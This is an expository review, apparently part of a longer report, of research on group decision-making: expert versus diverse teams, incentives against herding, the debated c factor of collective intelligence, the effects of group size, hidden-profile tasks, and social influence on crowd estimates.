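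In his main simulations, Duijf used teams of nine, with each member consulting five of 13 or 17 sources. He varied the sources' average reliability but kept its spread the same. Expert teams were more accurate when the average was 55 or 60 percent, and diverse teams were more accurate when it was 70 or 75 percent. At 65 percent the result was close. It made little difference whether members shared only their opinions or all their evidence, or whether they mistakenly counted the same evidence several times. When members shared only opinions, expert teams were at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than their best member, because any two experts disagreed no more than a quarter of the time.

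Duijf applies his model to citizens' assemblies. He estimates that the average voter answers a political question correctly less than 80 percent of the time, and probably less than 70 percent. This corresponds to the less reliable sources in his model, and experts did better with those sources. He therefore concludes that, for accuracy alone, the organisers of a small assembly should put expertise first, although moral or political reasons may outweigh this.

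Duijf acknowledges that the match between the model and real voters is only an informed estimate. The model also gives the expert team a large advantage, because it selects members using their exact probabilities of being right. An organiser preparing for a danger that has never occurred would not know these probabilities, and might choose people who are confident and well known but rely on poor sources. That would reduce the team's diversity without increasing its ability.

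### When ability wins

An earlier paper, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012), used a simulation that varied the differences between sources directly. Simulated agents chose the better of two options, such as the place with more food. Each agent looked at one clue at a time and decided as soon as a clue distinguished the options. Able agents checked the clues in order of reliability, and the others checked them in random order. Each group then took a majority vote.

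All the able agents checked the clues in the same order and made the same choices, so a group of them was no better than one. But when the clues differed greatly in reliability, a group of 100 random searchers was far less accurate than a single able agent. When the clues were similarly reliable, groups of five or more random searchers did better than the able agents. Together with Duijf's examples, this suggests that an organiser should first ask how much the available sources of information differ in reliability.

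Luan and colleagues also let the able agents learn the order of the clues from experience. When clues were similar and each agent had seen only 10 to 50 cases, the agents learned different orders, and a group of five did better than five random searchers. With complete experience, they all learned the same order and fell behind the random searchers again. Experts trained on different cases may therefore make a better panel than experts who have all mastered the same textbook. Small random errors in what the agents saw made each agent less accurate but, up to a point, made the group more accurate, because the agents no longer all made the same mistakes.

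### Rewards that keep diversity from eroding

A group that starts out diverse may not stay that way, because people copy whoever is doing well. In *Optimal Incentives for Collective Intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2017) modeled this with an outcome that depends on many factors. Each person in the model pays attention to one factor, and people gradually switch to the factors that earn others the highest rewards.

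Suppose, for example, that a harvest's success depends on rain, pests, seed quality and frost. Each is independently and equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and rain counts twice as much as each of the others. Rain then determines the outcome unless the other three factors all oppose it, which happens one time in eight. Someone who predicts the harvest from rain alone is right 87.5 percent of the time, and someone who predicts it from pests alone is right 62.5 percent of the time.

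If everyone earns a reward for being right, they all end up watching the rain, and the majority is right 87.5 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues' layered voting model has the same problem. Splitting a fixed prize among those who are right, as a betting market roughly does, encourages some people to watch something else, because when the rain is misleading, they share the prize with fewer others. But in this example about 72 percent of people still watch the rain, so the majority vote is no more accurate than before. Mann and Helbing likewise found that market-style rewards led to herding and limited the group's accuracy.

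They proposed rewarding people only when they are right and the majority is wrong. If everyone else watches the rain, a person who also watches it earns nothing, while a person who watches pests earns a reward one time in eight, so people switch away from the rain. If 40 percent watch the rain and 20 percent watch each of the other factors, the majority is right every time, and nobody can gain by switching.

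The scheme is harder to use outside a model. In the harvest example, it stops paying anyone once the group is perfectly accurate, so members would need a salary or some other reason to take part. It could also encourage dishonesty, because a forecaster who expects most colleagues to answer yes can earn the reward only by answering no, even if she thinks yes is more likely. The model rules this out by assuming that people report what their factor suggests. Like Wang and colleagues' layered voting, the scheme also depends on learning each outcome, so a panel on nuclear war would have to earn its rewards on other questions.

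## Tests of a general ability in small groups

In the models, the best group for one kind of problem can be a poor choice for another. Woolley and colleagues, however, inferred a general ability, the c factor, from tests of real groups. If some groups are good at most tasks, a short test could identify them, and whatever raised their scores should also help with dangers that nobody has foreseen. Yang and Sandberg need such an ability for their general defence. Researchers still dispute whether the c factor exists and, if it does, whether it is more than the intelligence of the members.

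### From task scores to a factor

In Woolley and colleagues' first study, 40 groups of three people worked for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed uses for a brick, completed patterns of shapes, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed out a difficult text. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the groups' scores on each pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation near 0 means that one is little help in predicting the other. All ten correlations were positive, ranging from 0.12 (brainstorming and moral judgement) to 0.50 (pattern puzzles and typing), with an average of 0.28.

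Factor analysis summarises such a table of correlations. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, which gives five tasks a total variance of 5. The first factor is the weighted sum of the five scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible. The second factor accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If groups that are good at one task are good at all of them, the first factor accounts for nearly all of the variance. If performance on each task is unrelated to performance on the others, all five factors account for equal shares.

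When every pair among k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor's share of the variance is

[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

For five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28, the first factor should explain about (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42 percent, of the variance. Woolley and colleagues found 43 percent for the first factor and 18 percent for the second. Tests of individual intelligence typically give 30 to 50 percent for the first factor, so the groups resembled individuals in this respect. The 43 percent overstates how much the tasks have in common, because the formula gives 20 percent even for five uncorrelated tasks, and chance raises the figure in a small sample. Based on the researchers' comparison with random data, a factor had to explain more than about 28 percent to count, and only the first did.

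The pattern in the scores was therefore probably real, but factor analysis cannot identify its cause. Groups might differ in a general ability to work together, in how clever their members are, or in how hard they try, and any of these would affect scores on every task.

### Members' intelligence and new tasks

Woolley and colleagues tested whether members' individual intelligence explained their group's c score, the weighted sum of its task results. Across the 192 groups in their two studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (r = 0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (r = 0.19).

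The researchers also tested whether c could predict performance on a criterion task, which is a task not used to calculate c. At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer. The result had a correlation of 0.52 with c, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence. With only 40 groups, the true correlation with c could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.7. The typing score alone had a correlation of 0.44 with the checkers result, so the other four tasks improved the prediction only a little.

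In the second study, groups designed a house, a garage and a pool under strict building rules. Among 63 people who did this task alone, intelligence predicted performance (correlation 0.33). Among groups, the correlation with average intelligence was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A sample of 63 is too small to distinguish between these correlations, so the results don't show that intelligence matters less when people work together.

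### Perceptiveness, turn-taking and the share of women

Woolley and colleagues then tested which features of a group predicted c. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not, but three others did. The first was the members' average score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of social perceptiveness in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is feeling or thinking. This score had a correlation of 0.26 with c. The second was the share of women, with a correlation of 0.23, which the researchers attributed mostly to women's higher scores on the eyes test. The third was how evenly members took turns speaking, which was measured in some groups with badges that recorded who was speaking. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have a lower c, and the correlation between c and the variation in speaking turns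 was −0.41. When the researchers analysed all three features together, only social perceptiveness remained statistically significant.

None of these studies tested whether changing how a group talked would raise its score. Equal turns may help a group use what its members know, but members may also take equal turns because they all have something useful to add. Making everyone speak for the same amount of time would therefore not necessarily improve a group's ability.

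Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) later tested whether perceptiveness matters when people cannot see each other, in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*. They gave 68 groups of four a 64-minute battery that included Sudoku, memory tests and typing. Some groups sat around a table, while others communicated only by text chat. The first factor accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41 percent in the online groups. Scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test predicted collective intelligence (c) almost equally well in both, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55. Engel and colleagues concluded that the test measures a broad ability to reason about other people's minds.

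The eyes test might predict group scores partly because it measures the members' verbal intelligence. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that the test partly measures vocabulary, since people have to choose between words for subtle mental states. Blanchard and colleagues used a different test, in which people identify the emotion in one half of a face while the other half shows a different emotion. Perceptiveness still predicted the scores of their two-person groups, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

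### The largest dataset

The most extensive evidence for the c factor comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley and Malone. They combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a single factor, which accounted for 44 percent of the variance on average. Collaboration process (how members work together) was the best predictor of c, followed by individual skill and group composition. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, reported in its summary, *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), that measures of process were about twice as important as skill.

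According to *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), all 22 studies in the dataset were the researchers' own, about half had been published, and all used an online test battery developed at MIT. The dataset left out other teams' published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. The pooled analysis is therefore good evidence that this team's battery gives consistent results, but it does not show whether other researchers using other tasks would find the same factor.

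Another weakness of the comparison between process and skill is that researchers can measure skill before a group meets but can observe process only while the group works. People who are making progress may find it easier to divide the work and agree on a plan, so good process may be partly a result of success. A measure of process may then predict a group's score very well even if teaching the same habits to another group would help much less than the prediction suggests.

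### Attempts to reproduce the factor

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Crede and Howardson reanalysed six samples, including those of Woolley and colleagues, and concluded that a general factor explains little of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. They objected that the factor, c, was only weakly related to some tasks. In the first study, it had a correlation of 0.86 with the pattern puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.38 with brainstorming. They also used simulations to argue that differences between individual members could produce most of the correlation between tasks. If two of a group's three members are bored and barely try, the group will do badly at everything, and its scores will look like evidence of low collective intelligence. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Crede thinks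 that team performance depends on several things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making skills, and that managers have been looking for a "silver bullet".

In their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) argued that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the weak correlations and that the data did not support the explanation based on members' effort and ability. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

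The reply is fairly convincing on the first objection. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculated that the c factor accounts for about 30 percent of the variance in a typical task, well below the 50 percent that some statisticians recommend. But when Rowe gave 85 people a standard test of individual intelligence, the general factor also accounted for only 30 percent. Anyone who rejects the c factor on this ground would have to reject much of the research on individual intelligence too. The second objection is harder to dismiss, although Woolley and colleagues' finding that motivation did not predict c is some evidence against the explanation about bored members.

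Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis studied 86 groups of three to five people who worked together over a chat program (*'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017). They first had 91 people do the four tasks alone, and those who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Among groups, however, the average correlation between tasks was −0.05. Barlow and Dennis concluded that the c factor reflects skill at working face to face, which is hard to reconcile with Engel and colleagues' results from text chat. Rowe and colleagues suspect that the tasks were poor tests of intelligence, but the trial with individuals suggests that the tasks could reveal a general ability where one existed.

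Barlow and Dennis's data also show that the first factor's share of the variance means little by itself. In Rowe and colleagues' tabulation, that share was 42 percent for a battery of three tasks, almost the same as in Woolley and colleagues' first study. But with only three tasks, it can never be lower than 33 percent.

Bates and Gupta found a general factor in three studies with a total of 106 groups, but they attributed it to the members. Rowe and colleagues report that average individual intelligence accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between these groups. Turn-taking, the eyes test and the share of women made no significant difference. Bates and Gupta's tasks included word puzzles and pattern problems known to be good measures of individual intelligence, so a strong link with the members' scores is less surprising than it would have been for typing or planning a shopping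 trip.

A 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but none of the independent researchers had fully reproduced it. This need not mean that anyone did anything wrong, because the independent teams often chose different tasks and most of the samples on both sides were small. Rowe and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the studies had too few groups to detect the expected relationships reliably.

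Rowe and colleagues also combined the results for criterion tasks in eight samples, seven of them from Woolley's team, with 857 groups in total. The average correlation between c and performance was 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.40. This was half the correlation of 0.52 that Woolley and colleagues had found with checkers. If scores follow a bell curve, a manager who chooses whichever of two groups has the higher c score would pick the better performer about 58 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.26, and about 67 percent of the time at 0.52.

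The c factor predicts performance on the criterion tasks about as well as members' average intelligence predicts group performance in the wider literature. It looks superior in the samples that measured both mainly because intelligence predicted unusually little in this small set of studies. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.06 with the criterion tasks in those samples, compared with an average of 0.28 in three earlier meta-analyses of group performance.

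### One factor, two or three

In *High-performing teams*, Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. The first covered pattern puzzles, brainstorming and memory, and the second covered vocabulary. These factors resemble a long-standing division of individual intelligence into fluid ability, used for reasoning about new problems, and crystallised ability, which draws on acquired knowledge.

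The result is suggestive at best, because two of the five tasks were vocabulary tests, which makes a separate vocabulary factor likely, and even the better model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Rowe and colleagues also report little or no relationship between the groups' total scores and turn-taking, the eyes test or the share of women. But the correlation for the eyes test was 0.27, almost identical to the 0.26 in Woolley and colleagues' much larger sample, and it fell short of significance because there were only 29 groups. The two teams' results on perceptiveness therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. The original findings for turn-taking and the share of women did not replicate, and both correlations had the opposite sign.

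The results differ most on the pattern puzzles. In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, the members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with how well the group did on these puzzles together. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the correlation was 0.19, although the individual and group tests were of the same type. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and its cause is unknown.

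Woolley and Riedl have since revised the single-factor account themselves. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the alternatives. This was especially true in established groups, whose members had had time to learn how to work together. The revised model keeps an overall collective intelligence but divides it into parts, so a group could be good at remembering past outbreaks but slow to notice a new one. Because the reanalysis uses the same data, it is not an independent replication.

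| Experiment | Groups | Tasks | Factors found | Link with members' own intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 groups of 2 to 5 | Varied, including typing and moral judgement | One | Weak (0.15) |
| Barlow and Dennis | 86 online groups of 3 to 5 | Brainstorming, choosing, negotiating and a mixed task | None | None found |
| Bates and Gupta | 106 groups of 2 to 4 | Mostly like intelligence tests | One | Very strong (about 80 percent of differences) |
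| Rowe and colleagues, 2024 | 29 groups of 2 to 5 | Puzzles, vocabulary, memory and brainstorming | Two | Weak for the total score (0.24), strong for pattern puzzles (0.69) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | 105 pairs | Reasoning and number problems | One | Strong (0.65) |

In general, the more a battery of tasks resembles an intelligence test, the more strongly a group's score correlates with the intelligence of its members. Because this "general" ability depends so much on the choice of tasks, it is a weak basis for predicting performance on untested tasks.

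### Process against skill

*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment whose results differ greatly from Riedl and colleagues' ranking. In it, 1,200 online workers took the eyes test and assigned imaginary students to rooms, subject to rules about who could live near whom. The researchers then deliberately formed 196 groups of three with different combinations of skill and perceptiveness, and gave them more problems of the same kind.

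Average skill had three times the effect of perceptiveness on a group's score. When the researchers predicted the scores of groups whose data they had held back, skill was nearly 12 times as important as perceptiveness. Groups whose members alternated their moves finished faster, and groups that chatted more took longer, but neither scored higher. Even the best of 100 statistical models accounted for less than half of the variation in scores, although the setting was simple and tightly controlled.

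Blanchard and colleagues also found that individual intelligence strongly predicted a pair's joint score, with a correlation of 0.65, though part of this arises because individuals and pairs took different halves of the same pattern test. Equal turn-taking did not predict the score. The pairs that gained most from collaboration spoke less equally than the low-scoring pairs, perhaps because the better-informed member took the lead.

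Neither experiment directly refutes Riedl and colleagues. Almaatouq and colleagues used a single type of problem with a measurable best answer and measured skill on that same problem, which made skill more likely to predict performance. Pairs also have less to coordinate than groups of five. The evidence on differences in thinking style is also mixed. In a chapter for the OECD, Woolley describes research in which moderately diverse groups had the highest collective intelligence, while very diverse ones struggled to agree on a strategy. Almaatouq and colleagues found no significant effect of this diversity.

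The claim that process matters more than skill is therefore too uncertain to justify choosing good listeners over people who understand the hazard, though perceptiveness is a sensible tie-breaker between equally competent candidates. Even if skill matters more, there is a practical reason to work on process, because a health ministry can change how its committees meet within weeks, whereas recruiting or training better epidemiologists takes years. But the studies of the c factor do not show which changes would help, because they mostly observed how groups already behaved. Selecting for skill is also difficult, because a government cannot observe its advisers handling a series of engineered pandemics the way Almaatouq and colleagues observed workers solving five room problems.

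### From an hour in the laboratory to a government

The groups in Rowe and colleagues' review had two to six members and usually spent no more than one or two hours on the tests. They also had a common aim, whereas a government consists of thousands of people in organisations that compete for money and influence. People in government also have different ranks, so the person who notices a danger may be unable to interrupt the person who decides. Small-group research is still relevant, because much of a government's work happens in meetings of about that size. But a high score for each committee would not show that the committees pass information to one another, or that anyone carries out what they decide.

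A general ability would also have to last to be useful. In two of the samples that Rowe and colleagues combined, researchers measured the outcome months after the test. Among 115 student groups that gave a presentation, typically a semester later, c had a correlation of 0.11 with the outcome. Among 248 teams of video-game players, c had a correlation of −0.15 with how much they improved over six months at detecting and correcting their errors. Better teams may have had less room to improve, and other results from the same players link c to success in competition. Even so, both correlations are well below the average of 0.26, and these studies resemble an institution's continuing work more than a single laboratory session does.

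The evidence for a single factor also depends on the kind of task. Blanchard and colleagues cite a comparison of earlier studies in which a single factor appeared only for well-structured tasks, those with a clear route to one correct answer. Explaining performance on tasks that involved ambiguity, planning or conflicting motives took several factors. Estimating how fast a virus spreads is fairly well structured, but deciding which borders to close, and who should bear the burden, is not. A group's results on the first kind of problem may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle the second.

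The real groups most like those in these tests are small teams with a shared aim and a short deadline, such as the officers on duty when a warning system indicates an incoming missile. An hour of testing might reveal something useful about such a team. But none of the criterion tasks in Rowe and colleagues' meta-analysis involved a real emergency. They were games, design exercises, student assignments and an imaginary accident on the moon.

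## Experiments that vary group size and communication

Studies of the c factor mostly observed groups as they were. To learn whether larger groups or different ways of communicating lead to better decisions, researchers have to vary group size or communication and compare the results. They have done this with crowds whose members never meet and with groups whose members see or discuss each other's answers.

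### Pooled guesses

Jack Soll of Duke University asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit into a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answer is $69. The Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports that the guesses range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70. On average, one randomly chosen guess misses by $45, the mean of two by $35, and the mean of three by $30, so the second person reduces the error by $10 and the third by only $5. According to Soll, going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50.

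If the guesses had followed a bell curve around the true value, the average error would have fallen by a factor of the square root of the number of people, to $32 with two and $26 with three. The error in Soll's crowd fell more slowly, probably because a few guesses were far too high, and one such guess can distort the average of a small group. The nearly perfect final figure comes from an exercise Soll uses to demonstrate the effect, and he warns that averaging does not always work.

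The first few people also matter most in a visual task. In *Wisdom of crowds benefits perceptual decision making across difficulty levels*, Saha Roy, Mazumder and Das (2021) showed 17 people photographs for a twentieth of a second each and asked how sure they were that a named object was there. The researchers then combined the ratings of random groups of every size up to 17. Larger groups made fewer errors, but the error rate reached its lowest level with fewer than 17 people. A weighted average of the ratings beat a majority vote, which counts a hesitant yes the same as a certain one. The researchers needed hundreds of trials with known answers to set the weights.

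An organiser who has records of forecasters' past accuracy can also leave out the less accurate ones. Soll and two co-authors studied a long-running survey of professional economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. When they picked economists at random, the average forecast of a larger group was always more accurate. When they ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten beat the average of everyone, and adding lower-ranked forecasters made the average less accurate. Ranking works for inflation and unemployment because new figures come out every few months to check the forecasts against.

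### Facts that only some members know

Averaging judgments helps little if each member's information favours the wrong answer. One doctor may know that several patients have an odd fever, and another may know that they all work at the same farm, but neither has reason to suspect a new disease. Psychologists study such situations with the hidden-profile task, in which they divide facts among the members so that each person's share favours a poor option and only the combined facts reveal the best one.

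Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, asked online groups to choose among four job candidates, A to D. Candidate D had four strengths, but in a group of four each member knew of only one. Candidates A and C each had two strengths, which three of the four members knew about, and one weakness, which only one member knew about. Each member's information therefore made A or C look best, and an immediate vote would have rejected D. The group could discover D's advantage only if members mentioned facts that few others had.

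Groups usually do badly at sharing information that only some members have. Tausczik and Huang cite a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups tended to discuss what most members already knew. This happens partly by chance, because more people can bring up a widely known fact. People also trust information that fits their first opinion, and a fact seems more important once somebody else confirms it.

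In the experiment, 836 people joined 55 groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32 on a discussion forum. They arrived at different times and left when they were satisfied with the answer. Larger groups brought out more of the rare facts: 28 percent in groups of four, 52 percent in groups of eight, 75 percent in groups of 16 and 91 percent in groups of 32. But members of larger groups agreed less. The most popular answer had the support of 88 percent of members in groups of four and 57 percent in groups of 32. Members of groups of eight were the most likely to choose D. Overall, only 21 percent of participants chose it, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

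Tausczik and Huang conclude that groups of eight were large enough to bring out the facts and small enough to agree on an answer. Among groups that shared more than three quarters of the rare facts, every member chose correctly in the groups of eight, compared with 36 percent in the groups of 16 and 25 percent in the groups of 32. However, only two of the 11 groups of eight shared that many. In the statistical analysis, groups of 32 came second to groups of eight, and groups of 16 did little better than groups of four, so performance did not decline steadily as groups grew beyond eight. The data support a trade-off between sharing facts and agreeing on an answer much better than they support any particular group size as the best.

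About half the members shared at least one fact whatever the size of the group, so people in large groups were not holding back to let others do the work. But many left too early. In the groups of 16 that eventually brought out every fact, 45 percent of members had left by the time the last one was shared. A committee that keeps its members in the room would avoid this, though even those who stayed to the end agreed less in the larger groups. Tausczik and Huang also point to earlier studies in which people shared rare knowledge more readily once they learned that they were the only expert on it.

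The result also depends on how many people hold each rare fact. Tausczik and Huang gave each one to a quarter of the members, so eight people in a group of 32 could mention it. In most earlier experiments, a single person held each rare fact regardless of group size, and two meta-analyses of such studies found that larger groups focused even more on common knowledge. The older design may better resemble the first days of a catastrophe, when one clinician or engineer has noticed something that nobody else has. Adding 20 colleagues who have not noticed it gives the group more to talk about without adding anyone who could bring it up.

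### Groups of 25 to 35

Thomas Malone's research group at MIT found a much larger best size. In the doctoral thesis *The more the merrier?*, Hashmi (2017) first found that online groups of 20 did better than groups of four under every time limit. She suspected that the online collaboration tool was compensating for the usual difficulties of large groups, but in a second study the tool also helped groups of four. She then tested sizes from 5 to 40 in steps of five. Scores rose with size, peaked at about 30 members with the tool and 25 without it, and then fell. *Is bigger better?*, by Hashmi, Shankaranarayanan and Malone, puts the best size for online groups at 25 to 35 and contrasts it with the five to seven members that research on face-to-face groups typically recommends.

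These scores come from a battery of tasks like those that produced the disputed c factor. Such batteries include work that members can divide, such as typing out a text, and 30 people can do more of it than five. A group of 30 also uses six times as many people, and its score does not show whether six separate groups of five would have achieved more. Hashmi's finding is therefore compatible with a best size of about eight for hidden profiles, where dividing the work is not enough because all the members have to reach the same answer. Student groups seem to do best at an even smaller size. *Better together?*, a report on another group experiment, cites a meta-analysis in which groups of three to five showed the largest benefits.

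### Coordination costs and complex tasks

Even two people have to spend effort on working together. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020) had 195 members of the public classify photographs from automatic cameras in a Mozambican national park. Everyone first practised alone, some on antelope species that are hard to tell apart and the rest on a mixture of easier animals. They all then classified antelopes, either alone or in pairs.

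Pairs worked more slowly than individuals throughout, and they were not consistently more accurate on simple questions, such as how many animals were in the picture. On the hardest question, naming the species, pairing helped only people without antelope training who worked with a trained partner. They did better than untrained people who worked alone or with each other. Trained people did not benefit from having a partner. Those who worked alone improved their accuracy on species by 40 percent over their starting level, compared with 24 percent for pairs in which both people were trained.

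Straub and colleagues advise managers to train people and let them work alone, and to form mixed pairs only where accuracy matters more than speed. The set-up probably made pairs look slow, because one partner entered the answers for both. The answers counted as correct were the combined judgements of earlier volunteers on the website, so nobody could score better than that crowd. The experiment did resemble the governance of rare risks in that participants never learned whether they had been right.

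Abdullah Almaatouq and three colleagues varied complexity more systematically in an experiment published in 2021. They used the same kind of room-assignment problem as in the later study of skill and perceptiveness, and made it more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. *Empirica*, a paper on the software behind the experiment, describes how people first worked alone, so the researchers could measure their skill, and then in teams that chatted and moved students at the same time. On complex problems, interacting teams were more efficient than the most efficient of the same number of people working separately. On simple problems they were not, because the time spent coordinating outweighed what they gained. The teams' solutions were better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals.

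The word "complex" covers two different difficulties, so this result need not conflict with Straub and colleagues' finding, though it seems to contradict it. A room problem has many parts that team members can work on at once, and anyone can check whether a new arrangement breaks a rule. Telling one antelope from another requires knowledge, which two people who lack it cannot produce by talking. Planning how to distribute a vaccine is more like the room problem, while recognising an unfamiliar virus under a microscope is more like identifying antelopes.

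### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people learn each other's guesses but cannot discuss them. Twelve groups of 12 students in Zurich answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two questions, every member's estimate for another two, and nothing for the other two. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 percent of the truth and less or nothing for a less accurate one, with no bonus for agreeing with the others.

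Many students did not know the right order of magnitude, so a few very large guesses raised the arithmetic mean. There had been 198 murders, and the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which multiplies n guesses together and takes the nth root. For guesses of 10, 100 and 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. The geometric mean of the murder guesses was 174. The choice of average changed the estimate for Galton's ox by only 11 pounds, but here it had a larger effect than communication among the students.

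Students who saw other people's estimates moved towards them, so the guesses became less diverse, but the group's error hardly changed. When the 12 guesses were ranked, the true value also lay about one place further from the middle than before. But the students became more confident. A minister who consulted such a group would see close agreement and might mistake it for accuracy. In an experiment by Soll and two colleagues, people who saw only four consultants' predictions trusted the consultants more when the predictions were similar.

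The title of Lorenz and colleagues' paper is stronger than this result. Under the diversity prediction identity, the average individual squared error equals the crowd's squared error plus the diversity of the estimates. If diversity falls from 50 to 20 while the crowd's squared error stays at 10, the average individual squared error falls from 60 to 30. Seeing other people's estimates thus made the typical student more accurate and left the crowd about as accurate as before. This helps anyone who has to rely on a single member, but it makes it harder for an organiser to judge from the spread of opinion how uncertain the answer is.

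*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the finding surprising because earlier research on the Delphi method had found that giving experts feedback on the group's answers or arguments made estimates more accurate. In that method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again before an organiser combines the results. People also influence each other without organised feedback. When Soll and his co-authors had people choose how to ask someone for the height of a Chicago skyscraper, 40 percent chose a question that included their own estimate. Most of those who wanted to seem competent did so, compared with a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the answer.

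### Who influences whom

Differences in who listens to whom may explain the conflicting results. Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested this in 2017 with online groups of 40, using tasks such as estimating the calories in a meal. Social influence made the average estimate more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone saw the estimates of the same number of other people. In centralised networks, where one person had far more influence than the rest, the group's accuracy depended on whether that person was accurate (Becker, 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*).

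An average can improve in this way because people with poor estimates tend to revise them more. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 95 and 145, an average of 110. The first two are fairly sure and keep their guesses. The third moves halfway towards the average of the other two, to about 119, and the group's average falls to about 101. If all three had moved halfway towards the average of the others, the group's average would have stayed at 110. Influence therefore helps only to the extent that people who are wrong are also less sure, which is likely for calorie estimates but doubtful for questions on which confident people are often mistaken.

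Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that its effect depends on what people believed at the start. They represent a group's final estimate as

final estimate = ω × (leader's guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of all guesses)

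where ω, between 0 and 1, is the leader's extra influence. Suppose that the truth is 100, that nine people guess 90 and that one guesses 5,000. The plain average is 581. If one of the nine is the leader and ω is one third, the group's estimate is 417, which is still poor but closer. When a few guesses are wildly high, giving extra weight to someone picked at random will usually help, because that person is probably not one of the wild guessers.

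The researchers then reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and of Becker, with 2,885 people and 54 tasks. More centralised influence was associated with smaller errors when the first estimates had a long tail of high values, while decentralised influence did better when they were distributed more evenly around the middle. This reconciles much of the earlier disagreement, but the theoretical argument is based only on how often a group with a leader comes closer to the truth, not on how large its errors can be. In the example, the leader has a one in ten chance of being the person who guessed 5,000, in which case the group's estimate is 2,054. Using the median would give 90 every time without any leader, so it is the better remedy when one gross error could be fatal.

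The quality of the information that people receive matters too. In French and Japanese experiments published in 2017, Bertrand Jayles and colleagues let people revise their estimates after seeing a summary of others' answers. The researchers sometimes secretly added accurate information to the summary. Social influence made the groups more accurate, and the added information improved their accuracy further. Because people tend to underestimate large quantities, the researchers' model also predicted that a moderate amount of false information would help if it was too high. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that showing people all the other estimates improved accuracy about as much as showing them only the average. Outside a laboratory, nobody has the true answer to add to the summary, and a dishonest source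 could mislead the group through the same openness to influence.

### Small discussions inside a large crowd

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk and so find out why others disagreed with them, which they cannot do when they see only each other's numbers. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. In groups of five, they then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again privately.

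The average of all 5,180 first answers had an error 52 percent smaller than a typical individual's. After discussion, the average of just four group answers, from 20 people in total, had an error 49 percent smaller than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. One or two group answers were no more accurate than the average of the first answers from the same 5 or 10 people. When averaged, the private answers people gave after the discussion were generally even more accurate than the group answers.

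Extra time to think did not cause the improvement, because a second attempt at the four questions that nobody discussed reduced the error by less than 3 percent. Navajas and colleagues also tried to reproduce the group answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but the real groups were more accurate than all seven. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they did.

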